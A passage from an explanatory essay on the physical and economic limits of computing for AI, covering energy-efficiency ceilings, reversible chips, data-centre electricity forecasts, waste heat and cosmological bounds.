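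Forethought estimates that this is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above present chips, which it says perform 10^13 FLOP per joule. That is close to the B200's rate for 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the B200 performs about 5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so the gap is nearly seven orders of magnitude. If efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, closing a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 45 years.

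Ten erasures is optimistic. An 8-bit multiplier built like the 4-bit circuit above would have 64 AND gates and 56 two-output adders, which would produce 176 intermediate bits. An ordinary chip overwrites all of them in the next calculation. At one erasure per bit, the ceiling falls to about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. To erase only ten bits, the circuit would have to undo most of its intermediate steps, which is already a form of reversible computing.

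The efficiency of today's technology will stop improving far below the Landauer limit. If an 8-bit operation erases ten bits, a 4-bit one should erase about five, which takes at least 1.4 × 10^-20 joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the least energy today's technology can reach is 2.1 × 10^-16 joule, about 15,000 times as much. A factor of 60 comes from switches that use more than the minimum energy so that they work reliably. Another factor of 60 comes from switching 300 transistors to erase five bits. The remaining factor of four comes from the wires and from the chance that some quantities turn out worse than their midpoints.

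### How efficient the brain is

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Estimates of how much computing it does differ enormously, and so do the resulting estimates of its efficiency in FLOP per joule. The table includes estimates from Moravec, Carlsmith and Kurzweil, and a figure of 10^18 operations per second from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025). The last two columns show how many brains a 20-watt machine could match if it reached the central estimate for CMOS with 4-bit numbers, or the Landauer limit with ten erasures per operation.

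| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | Operations per joule | Brains on 20 watts, CMOS ceiling | Brains on 20 watts, Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | 940 | 6 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 94 | 600,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 10^15 | 5 | 30,000 |
| *AI Compute Architecture* | 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | 0.1 | 600 |
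| Carlsmith, probably more than enough | 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 0.0001 | 0.6 |

A B200 needs about 430 watts to perform 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so by Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation, the brain is about 20 times as efficient. If chips' efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, they would catch up in nine years, well before they reached the CMOS ceiling. But if the brain performs 10^18 operations per second, CMOS chips would probably never match its efficiency.

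The highest estimate, 10^21 operations per second, conflicts with thermodynamics unless the brain is extremely efficient. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. At the estimated rate, the brain could therefore erase no more than about seven bits per operation, and it would have to do so with almost no wasted energy. Nerve cells are unlikely to be that efficient, which is a reason to doubt that the brain computes so much.

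The singularity argument requires the physical limits on computing to be far above the human level. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, the Landauer limit allows 600,000 times as much computing as a brain for the same power, or about 19 doublings. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, that would take 38 years once machines were as efficient as the brain. CMOS alone allows six or seven doublings. A machine can also use more than the brain's 20 watts, which would let it exceed the brain by far more.

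Brains and chips differ more in the energy they use for learning. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. At the B200's peak efficiency, the 10^25 FLOP that Ord gives for pre-training a language model would take about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, or 230 times as much. Real training runs use more energy because chips run below their peak speed and data centres also need power for cooling and networks.

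### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so Landauer considered a computer that kept a record of every step. He dismissed the idea because the records would quickly fill the memory, as Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts. In 1973, his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem with a computer that runs the calculation forward while keeping the records, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backward. The backward run clears the records without erasing them, because each step restores the state before it. This method takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold the records until they are cleared.

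Such a computer needs logic gates whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. An AND gate is unsuitable because its output is 0 for three of the four possible inputs. The Toffoli gate solves this problem with three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if both of the others are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

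Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also moves its charge gently. When an ordinary chip connects a wire to the full voltage at once, it loses ½CV² as heat, where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, and the path has resistance R, the loss is

(RC / t) × CV²

provided that t is much longer than RC. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. If t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the ordinary amount, and taking twice as long halves it again. The remaining energy flows back to the power supply, ready for the next operation.

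*RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing reversible chips, explains that charge in a real circuit can flow back only if the circuit reverses the calculation that put it there. Otherwise, the chip loses the bit's entire switching energy, which in present chips is at least 10^-16 joule per gate, about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic could therefore save a great deal of energy even in chips that operate far above that limit.

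According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), there is no known minimum for the heat that a reversible gate must release. But reversible gates have to run more slowly to save energy. In *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), the technology chief of Vaire, a London company that develops reversible chips, says that a chip at half the clock speed needs a quarter of the power, so two such chips can do the same work as one at full speed with half the energy.

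This exchange makes sense only when energy is expensive and chips are cheap. Suppose that the chips for a job cost h and the electricity costs e. If we run the chips n times more slowly and buy n times as many, the total is

n × h + e / n

which is lowest when n is the square root of e/h. For the H100, the electricity costs a tenth as much as the chip, so slowing down would not pay at all. Halving the electricity bill would save $1,500 and add $30,000 for a second chip. A hundredfold saving would be worthwhile only if electricity cost 10,000 times as much as the chips. The calculation assumes that a reversible chip costs the same as an ordinary one, although it needs additional circuits. It also leaves out the cost of cooling and the advantage of packing cooler chips more closely together.

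Transistors leak current all the time, which also limits how much energy slower operation can save. The longer each step takes, the more energy leaks away during it, until slowing down further saves nothing. The power supply loses energy too. As much energy flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and the saving depends on the supply recovering most of it. If the supply lost 5 per cent of that energy in every cycle, the chip could never use less than a twentieth of the usual energy.

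### What test chips have recovered

US government advisers recommended reversible logic in 1984, and about a dozen research programmes have since made adiabatic test chips. Nearly all of these chips used external inductors to recycle energy. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, has its own power supply on board. In August 2025 it used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

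Vaire had hoped to save more energy. Before the chip arrived, Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that simulations had predicted a saving of 50 per cent. In *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, Vaire measures savings by a recovery factor, which is the energy that the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. A factor of 1 means that the chip recovers none of the energy, a factor of 2 means half, and a factor of 100 means 99 per cent.

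| Circuit | Recovery factor | Share of energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip | 1 | 0% |
| Ice River, adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Ice River, array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
| Simulation before the test | 2 | 50% |

The factors for Ice River come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a second-hand account that misstates a recovery factor of 1.77 as 177-fold. However, its figure for the adder is consistent with the 30 per cent that Science News reported.

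A chip that uses 30 per cent less energy performs 43 per cent more operations per joule, which is about what ordinary AI chips gain in a year. The comparison favours Ice River because the test covered only simple circuits such as adders. But the chip was also held back by an old 22-nanometre process and by unoptimised logic, since Vaire had spent most of its effort on the power supply. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because adiabatic computing is slow.

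Designers also need new software such as RENESIS, which converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one and calculates whether the energy recovered is worth the extra wires and steps. Adiabatic chips would suit AI better than most uses, since they work best on highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. Experiments so far show that energy recovery works, but not that it can raise efficiency a hundredfold at a reasonable speed and price.

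### The limits for a kilogram of matter

If a computer released no heat at all, quantum mechanics would still limit its speed. To perform an operation, it has to change from one state into another that is clearly different, and quantum systems with little energy change slowly. Take a system in an equal mixture of two states, one with no energy and one with energy 2E, so that its average energy is E. The two parts oscillate at different rates, and after a time

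t = h / (4E)

they are exactly half a cycle out of step, where h is Planck's constant. At that moment the system is perfectly distinguishable from its starting state. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that no other system with the same average energy can do this faster. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations per second. The energy only has to be present in the computer. It does not have to become heat, so this limit doesn't contradict the claim that reversible gates have no minimum loss.

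Hans Bremermann had published a similar limit in 1962. He converted a computer's entire mass to energy with E = mc² and divided that energy by Planck's constant to get about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. The Margolus–Levitin theorem puts the maximum number of operations per second at four times that figure.

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd used the theorem to work out how much one kilogram of matter in one litre could compute if all its mass became energy. To find its memory capacity, he calculated the entropy of that energy as hot radiation, since entropy measures how many different states a system can be in.

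| Step | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | E = mc² | 9.0 × 10^16 J |
| Speed | 4E / h | 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second |
| Temperature | T, from the energy density of radiation | about 590 million K |
| Memory | 4E / (3kT ln 2) | 2.1 × 10^31 bits |

Each bit could change 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. A bit would change nearly ten billion times while light crossed the litre, so most of the work would have to happen in parallel, with little communication between the parts. The computer would also be hard to contain, because an open surface at that temperature would radiate about as much power as the Sun, and the machine would lose all its energy in less than a billionth of a second.

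More memory might fit in the same space, but gravity sets a limit. Jacob Bekenstein derived it in 1981 by imagining that someone drops an object into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, while the black hole grows, and its own entropy rises with its surface area. For an object of energy E and radius R, the smallest possible rise corresponds to

2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If the object contained more information than this, total entropy would fall, contrary to the second law. For a one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, nearly a hundred billion times the memory that Lloyd calculated.

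Lloyd also considered compressing the kilogram until it became a black hole, with a radius of about 1.5 × 10^-27 metre. Its maximum number of operations per second would be the same as before, but it could hold only about 4 × 10^16 bits. Signals would cross it in roughly the time of one operation, so it would no longer have to work in parallel. By his estimate, it would perform about 10^32 operations before evaporating after about 10^-19 second. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute in a controlled way.

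In 2000, an ordinary computer performed about 10^10 operations per second. Lloyd's limit is 40 orders of magnitude higher, or 133 doublings, and he estimated that Moore's law would reach it in 250 years, in about 2250. Markov gives a figure of only 150 years, but that would require a doubling in less than every 14 months.

Converting a computer's entire mass into energy is the least realistic part of the calculation. In ordinary matter, a few electronvolts of energy hold each atom in place. If a kilogram of silicon could use one electronvolt per atom for computing, or about 3.4 million joules, the Margolus–Levitin limit would be 2 × 10^40 operations per second. That is 10^25 times the speed of an H100 but ten orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. At Moore's pace, computers would reach this lower limit almost 70 years sooner than Lloyd's.

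### Loose limits and broken limits

Markov warns that limits like Lloyd's are too loose to affect practical computers. They rule out machines that no one knows how to build, but don't show whether anyone can build much slower ones. He contrasts Lloyd's result, and a 600-year limit from the physicist Lawrence Krauss, with the chip industry's own 2014 forecast that technical and economic problems would end Moore's law in 10 to 20 years. The industry's forecast was much more useful. Ten years later, density growth on TSMC's roadmap had slowed to a fraction of its old rate, although the laws of physics still allowed more than a hundred doublings.

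Kurzweil claims that physics allows trillions of times more computing than the Singularity requires. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that engineers can achieve it. Markov points out that even the Landauer limit has little bearing on present chips, because they spend more energy on moving data than on logic.

Limits closer to practice have the opposite weakness, because engineers sometimes get round them. Optics seemed to show that a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not print features much smaller than 70 nanometres. Manufacturers still used such lasers for the 45-nanometre to 22-nanometre generations, and later for 14 nanometres, by calculating how the light would blur and distorting the mask to compensate. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for CMOS could fail similarly, since it depends on assumptions about wires, voltages and circuit design. Forecasts can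 also be too hopeful. The industry once expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz, but they stayed at 3 to 4.

Markov found one fundamental limit that is reasonably tight, which is Fisher's 1988 result that the speed of signals limits how much parallel processing can speed up a computer. Suppose a signal can reach only the neighbouring processor in one step. After t steps, a result can depend only on processors within a distance of t. A flat chip has about t² of these, and each has worked for at most t steps, so together they have done at most about t³ steps of work. In three dimensions, the limit is about t⁴.

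A calculation that takes a trillion steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 on a three-dimensional one, however many processors there are. Stacking transistors could make such calculations faster, but only if the number of layers kept growing with the size of the problem, so a chip with two or three layers gains little.

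## How much energy, material and space could computing use?

Total computing speed is FLOP per joule multiplied by the joules available each second, so more efficient chips and a larger power supply multiply each other's effect. AI now uses less than 1 per cent of the world's electricity, so it could grow enormously before reaching a physical limit. Grid connections, memory chips and money are much tighter constraints over the next few years, but over a few decades the planet's ability to shed heat becomes one of the tightest.

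### Electricity for data centres

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh and expects about 950 TWh in 2030 in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

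AI's share follows from the agency's growth rates. Between 2025 and 2030, electricity use triples in data centres built for AI and rises by 40 per cent in the others, according to IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). If the AI sites used x TWh in 2025, then

3x + 1.4 × (485 − x) = 950

and x is about 170.

| Data centres | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for AI | 170 TWh | 510 TWh | 25% |
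| Others | 315 TWh | 440 TWh | 7% |
| All | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 14% |

The AI sites therefore drew about 19 gigawatts (GW) on average in 2025, or 0.6 per cent of the world's electricity. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) puts the world total at 28,600 TWh.

The largest sites are growing much faster than the average. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times that of Colossus 2, the largest today. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. In two years their combined power capacity rose from less than 2 GW to about 17 GW, and it will reach about 50 GW if companies finish them all, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*.

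The world's data centres can draw about 120 GW, but they use 485 TWh a year, an average of 55 GW. One reason for the gap is that operators often reserve a larger grid connection than they need at first and install the servers gradually.

AI's total electricity use has risen despite better efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI sites rose by 50 per cent in 2025. More people used AI, and they used it for tasks that need more energy. Generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

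### Grids, memory and packaging

The world as a whole isn't short of new power stations. Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, expects countries to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, up from 5,000 GW in the last ten. Data centres need another 120 GW by 2030, which is 1 per cent of the expected addition.

The difficulty is getting electricity to particular places quickly. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, where other customers also need the grid. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more capacity than the grid can supply at its peak. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects, including power stations and storage as well as large consumers, are waiting for a connection, according to IEA figures reported by Infobae. A solar or wind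 farm takes one to five years to complete, and a transmission line can take three to five times as long. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years, so it may be ready long before the transmission line it needs.

Some American developers are avoiding the queue by building gas power stations on site. A site that relies on its own generators needs spare ones for breakdowns and sudden peaks, and the load of AI servers can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that such sites need 30 to 70 per cent more generating equipment than they would to meet demand alone. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, which would supplement the grid but not replace it.

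AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. This memory has become scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The *World Energy Outlook* also lists shortages of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, and of electrical equipment such as transformers. It forecasts that these shortages will last for years and has lowered its forecast of data-centre electricity use because of them.

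These shortages will probably delay growth without setting a permanent ceiling, because high prices encourage companies to build more factories, but the delay may be large. If AI's electricity use triples by 2030, as the IEA forecasts, and chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, AI's computing power will grow about 16-fold in five years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, which would amount to 98-fold growth over five more years. Either the IEA's forecast is much too low, or the growth in chip sales will slow well before 2030.

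### A budget of 23 or 32 orders of magnitude

In March 2025, Forethought estimated how far AI could grow if only physical limits constrained it. It measured this growth in effective compute, which includes gains from better software. The factors in the estimate multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

Forethought estimated that the power available to AI chips on Earth could grow by about five orders of magnitude. The chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, so their share could rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. Solar power could then increase the energy that the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Together these increases give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 100,000. Capturing all the Sun's light would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

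Chips close to the Landauer limit would add another six orders of magnitude. For software, Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would need 10^29 FLOP of training, while a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24. If each operation is equally useful in both, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might add four to ten more. The software gain would then be nine to fifteen orders, with a midpoint of twelve. The total is 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's light.

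Forethought calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in the results. Caution about the inputs is warranted, because its figure for AI's share of electricity is already out of date. The share is now 0.6 per cent, so it can rise only 17- to 50-fold before it reaches 10 to 30 per cent. This lowers the factor of 300,000 to between 50,000 and 150,000, which is still about five orders of magnitude.

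The 3,000-fold rise in energy capture is harder to defend. The world's electricity use averages 3.3 terawatts (TW, thousands of gigawatts), and 3,000 times that is about 9,800 TW. The land surface receives roughly 27,500 TW of sunlight, so covering all of it with panels of 25 per cent efficiency would produce only about 6,900 TW. If the multiplier applies to all energy use, about 20 TW, the result is 60,000 TW, more than twice the sunlight that falls on land. People would have to cover much of the ocean as well. Panels on 5 per cent of the land, an area nearly the size of Australia, would produce about 340 TW. If AI took 30 per cent of that, its power use would grow about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude.

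The software estimate depends heavily on the training compute assumed. Ord puts the pre-training of a modern language model at 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what Forethought assumed for GPT-6. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match a person, its training would be only one order of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and the room for improvement would be five to eleven orders of magnitude.

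| Source of growth | Forethought | More cautious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 orders | 5 orders |
| Chip efficiency | 6 orders | 2 orders (today's technology only) |
| Power captured on Earth | 5 orders | 3.7 orders |
| Total on Earth | 23 orders | about 11 orders |

Using cautious inputs halves the number of orders of magnitude, which divides the total increase in effective compute by about a trillion. The increase is still a hundred-billionfold, including a factor of about 500,000 from hardware and energy.

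### How quickly growth would use up the energy

Exponential growth exhausts even a large margin within decades. If AI's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves 1.4-fold, power use must grow by 2.5/1.4, or about 1.8-fold. Five orders of magnitude then last

ln(100,000) / ln(2.5/1.4) = about 20 years

Starting from 19 GW in 2025, AI would pass these levels:

| Level | Average power | Year reached |
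|---|---|---|
| The world's electricity use in 2025 | 3.3 TW | 2034 |
| The world's present use of all energy | about 20 TW | 2037 |
| 100,000 times AI's power in 2025 | 1,900 TW | 2045 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 TW | 2053 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 TW | 2090 |

The later dates show that the present growth rate can't last even if physical limits are very high, though they are absurd as forecasts. Once chips reached the efficiency ceiling for today's technology, probably around 2040, power use would have to grow by the full 2.5-fold a year to sustain that rate, and the five orders of magnitude would run out about two years sooner.

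Lack of money would probably stop this growth first. Price-performance is rising 1.49-fold a year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing requires spending to grow almost 1.7-fold a year. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025. Ten years of such growth would raise that investment to about $70 trillion a year, more than half of what the world economy now produces. AI could enlarge the economy, but output would have to grow at an unprecedented rate to keep up.

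Materials could also slow growth before sunlight does. If a data centre contains 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, known copper reserves of about a billion tonnes would be enough for 33 TW, which AI would reach around 2038, with no copper left for power lines or anything else. Engineers could use aluminium instead in many places, and mining companies could turn to poorer ores, so copper is not a firm limit. But replacing one material after another at this pace of growth would require whole industries to rebuild every few years.

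The IEA's forecast implies much slower growth. The agency expects power for AI to grow by 25 per cent a year up to 2030. If that rate continued, a rise of five orders of magnitude would take 52 years.

### Waste heat

The Earth can lose the heat from computers only by radiating it into space. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight and radiates the same amount. If people add heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat too. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so 1 per cent more heat raises the temperature at which the Earth radiates by about a quarter of a per cent, or 0.6 °C. The surface warms more than this, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

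One per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs is about 1,200 TW, or 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is 60 times the world's present energy use, and on the timetable above, AI alone would reach it in 2044. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 watts of heating per square metre and warms the surface by roughly 3 °C, so 1,200 TW of new heat would warm it by about 2 °C.

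That limit applies to fission and fusion, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Clean fusion would solve the carbon dioxide problem but would still add heat. Burning fossil fuels also adds new heat, as does solar power collected in space and beamed to Earth, since that light would otherwise have missed the planet.

Solar panels on the ground mostly move heat that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Sunlight that would have warmed the soil becomes electricity and then heat in a data centre. But panels add heat when they are darker than the surface they cover. Suppose a desert receives an average of 250 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 35 per cent of it, while panels reflect only 10 per cent. The panels then absorb about 62 more watts per square metre than the desert would. At 25 per cent efficiency, they also produce about 62 watts of electricity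 per square metre, so solar power in a bright desert adds as much heat to the planet as fusion would. Over dark forest or ocean, it would add almost none.

The planet's heat limit therefore depends on how and where people produce the power. With fission or fusion, computing on Earth could use roughly 60,000 times as much power as AI does now before its heat alone caused about 2 °C of warming. The limit would be lower if other industries grew too. Solar power could support more computing, but only by covering a large part of the planet.

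### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit would radiate its heat directly into space and send only its results to Earth. In a suitable orbit, it would also have sunlight almost all the time. A solar panel there receives about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre, more than five times the average in a sunny desert.

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away. On Earth, air or water cools the chips, whereas a satellite has to radiate all its heat from panels. A surface at temperature T radiates

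ε × σ × T⁴

watts per square metre, where σ is a constant of nature and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates. With an emissivity of 0.9, a radiator at 300 kelvin (27 °C) gives off about 410 watts per square metre from each side. A gigawatt of computing would need about 1.2 square kilometres of two-sided radiators, and more if sunlight fell on them. The main radiators of the International Space Station remove about 70 kilowatts, so this is some 14,000 times as much. Hotter radiators can be smaller. At 350 kelvin, 0.65 square kilometres would be enough.

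Cooling doesn't rule out orbital computing. The solar panels for a gigawatt would cover about 3 square kilometres at 25 per cent efficiency, more than twice the area of the radiators. Weight is the greater obstacle. Even if panels, radiators and chips together weighed only 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes and need a hundred launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Putting the 90 GW that AI is due to add by 2030 into orbit would take 9,000 launches. Operators would also have to protect the chips from radiation and replace them without technicians on site.

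Data centres in orbit could become useful if launches became very cheap or communities on Earth refused to host more data centres. They would not ease the shortage of memory and chip packaging, because satellites need the same chips.

### A computer as large as the Earth's orbit

Forethought's last nine orders of magnitude come from surrounding the Sun with collectors to capture all its light, of which the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion. At the Earth's distance, the collectors would have to cover 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. If each square metre weighed one kilogram, they would weigh about 85 per cent as much as Mercury. Collectors closer to the Sun could be smaller, but they would run hotter. No one has shown how to take a planet apart and turn it into machinery.

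A machine of that size would also be slow if it had to act as a single mind. An H100 runs at up to about 1.83 gigahertz, and light travels 16 centimetres in one clock cycle. Parts of a computer that are further apart than that can't send each other a signal within one cycle. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so they need 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. The next table compares that time with the time light takes to cross machines of different sizes.

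| Size | Time for light to cross | Clock cycles | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 centimetres | 0.5 nanoseconds | 1 | 2.7 million times faster |
| 1 kilometre, a large data centre | 3.3 microseconds | 6,100 | 450 times faster |
| 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 120 million | 44 times slower |
| 300 million kilometres, across the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 1.8 trillion | 670,000 times slower |

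Real signals take longer, because light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum and switches add delays. A computer as wide as the Earth's orbit would take more than 18 hours to complete a thought that required as many exchanges between distant parts as a tenth of a second of human thinking.

These delays limit the speed of one closely connected mind but not the total amount of computing. Millions of separate minds could each occupy a single data centre and exchange messages occasionally. Most of the Sun's energy would therefore be much more useful for running more minds, or for problems that divide into independent parts, than for making one mind think faster.

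Cooling also trades speed for efficiency. Halving the temperature of a computer and its radiator lets each joule erase twice as many bits, but the radiator gives off only a sixteenth as much heat. It can therefore support only an eighth as many erasures per second.

A civilisation spreading beyond the Sun could not keep growing exponentially, even if it expanded at the speed of light. The distance it could reach would grow in proportion to time, so the volume would grow with the cube of time and double whenever the elapsed time increased by 26 per cent. After a hundred years of expansion, the next doubling would take 26 years, and after a thousand years it would take 260.

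The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated the final limit on computing in 2004. The accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. The acceleration also gives empty space a minimum temperature of about 10^-30 kelvin, which sets the lowest possible Landauer limit on the energy used per bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives about 10^120 bits for all future computing. That is about 400 doublings from a single bit, or 600 years at one doubling every 18 months. The result is useful mainly for showing that a limit exists, since any practical form of Moore's law would fail centuries earlier.

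### Whether ecological limits come first

Some critics expect ecological damage to stop the growth long before physical limits do. In his essay *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Kent Peacock argues that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate climate change, the loss of species and technology's dependence on a healthy biosphere. He wants research on computing to continue but thinks people should not count on future AI to rescue them from an ecological crisis that is already under way.

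This claim is about whether societies will remain stable enough to build the machines, so calculating the available sunlight does not answer it. Chip making relies on a long chain of suppliers that war, drought or economic collapse could break. Computing is still a small part of the ecological problem. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total. But these emissions are rising fast, and Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports a forecast increase of 70 per cent by 2030, with gas supplying about 60 per cent of the electricity for American AI data centres and coal supplying about half for Chinese ones.

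In *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, Lahoz-Beltra (2014) concluded that if the information stored on the Internet kept growing exponentially, the Internet would need all the world's electricity by about 2062, and the Singularity could not arrive in 2045 with present technology. He assumed that the Internet (his "noosphere", an old term for the sphere of human thought) held 1,000 exabytes (10^21 bytes) in 2013 and that information technology used 2 per cent of the world's electricity, as much as 30 nuclear power stations produce.

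The calculation contains several errors. In the text, information doubles every two years, but the program uses the equation y′ = 2y, under which it doubles about every four months. The 2045 figure of 4.3 × 10^12 exabytes is instead based on doubling every year. The energy figures follow none of these rates but rise by 30 power stations a year, from 30 in 2013 to 990 in 2045 and about 1,500 in 2062. By 2045, information would have grown more than four-billionfold and energy use only 33-fold, so the model implicitly assumes that storing a byte will take 130 million times less energy than in 2013.

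If energy use had doubled every two years from 2 per cent, it would have reached 100 per cent in about 2024. Data centres used 1.5 per cent that year. The two percentages cover slightly different equipment, but that can't explain such a large gap. Efficiency gains offset most of the growth in data, and a model that assumes a fixed amount of energy per byte leaves them out.

Lahoz-Beltra also makes a more useful suggestion, which is to model the Internet and electricity with the equations ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. The Internet is the predator and electricity is the prey, so the Internet shrinks when electricity becomes scarce and grows again when supply recovers. He presents this as a metaphor, and his proposal for DNA computers that could multiply or shut down as needed is pure speculation. But ordinary data centres can already adjust their demand, and the IEA recommends that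 grid operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to use less power when supply is short.

The best reply to the ecological argument is that computing could change the world with far less than the Sun's output. If computing were limited to 3.3 TW, the world's current electricity consumption, it could still perform about 10^27 FLOP per second at the central estimate of what today's chip technology could achieve with 16-bit numbers. By Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, this equals nearly a trillion brains, or more than a hundred for every person alive. A tenth of the electricity would be enough for about eleven per person.

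This reply depends on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If a brain performs 10^21 operations per second, Carlsmith's upper figure, all the world's electricity would run the equivalent of fewer than a million brains on such chips. Energy would then be a serious obstacle to a singularity, and the room to expand supply beyond today's level would matter a great deal.

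## What does determinism have to do with the limits of computing?

Physical determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Engineers build chips to behave as if this were true of their circuits, and some of the energy a chip uses goes into making it give the same answer every time. Even if determinism is true of the whole world, there are limits to how much of the future a computer can calculate. In chaotic systems such as the weather, each doubling of computing power extends the forecast by at most a fixed amount, and there are some questions that no computer can answer, however fast it is.

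### What it costs to get the same answer every time

Heat makes every part of a circuit jitter. A chip keeps a bit at 0 or 1 with an energy barrier E, which the bit has to cross in order to change. The jitter typically supplies an energy of about kT, and the chance that it supplies as much as E is roughly

error rate = exp(−E / kT)

Solving for the barrier gives E = kT × ln(1 / error rate). For one error in 10^17 switches, the logarithm is 39, so the barrier must be about 39 kT. At 300 kelvin this is 1.6 × 10^-19 joule, or 56 times the Landauer limit. This is near the midpoint of the range Ho and colleagues chose for the energy per switch.

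If a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors switch on each clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches per second, so an error rate of one in 10^17 would mean about 150 errors per second.

| Error rate per switch | Barrier | Energy at 300 K | Errors on a chip like the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^9 | 21 kT | 8.6 × 10^-20 J | 15 billion per second |
| 1 in 10^17 | 39 kT | 1.6 × 10^-19 J | 150 per second |
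| 1 in 10^20 | 46 kT | 1.9 × 10^-19 J | one every 7 seconds |
| 1 in 10^27 | 62 kT | 2.6 × 10^-19 J | one every 2 years |

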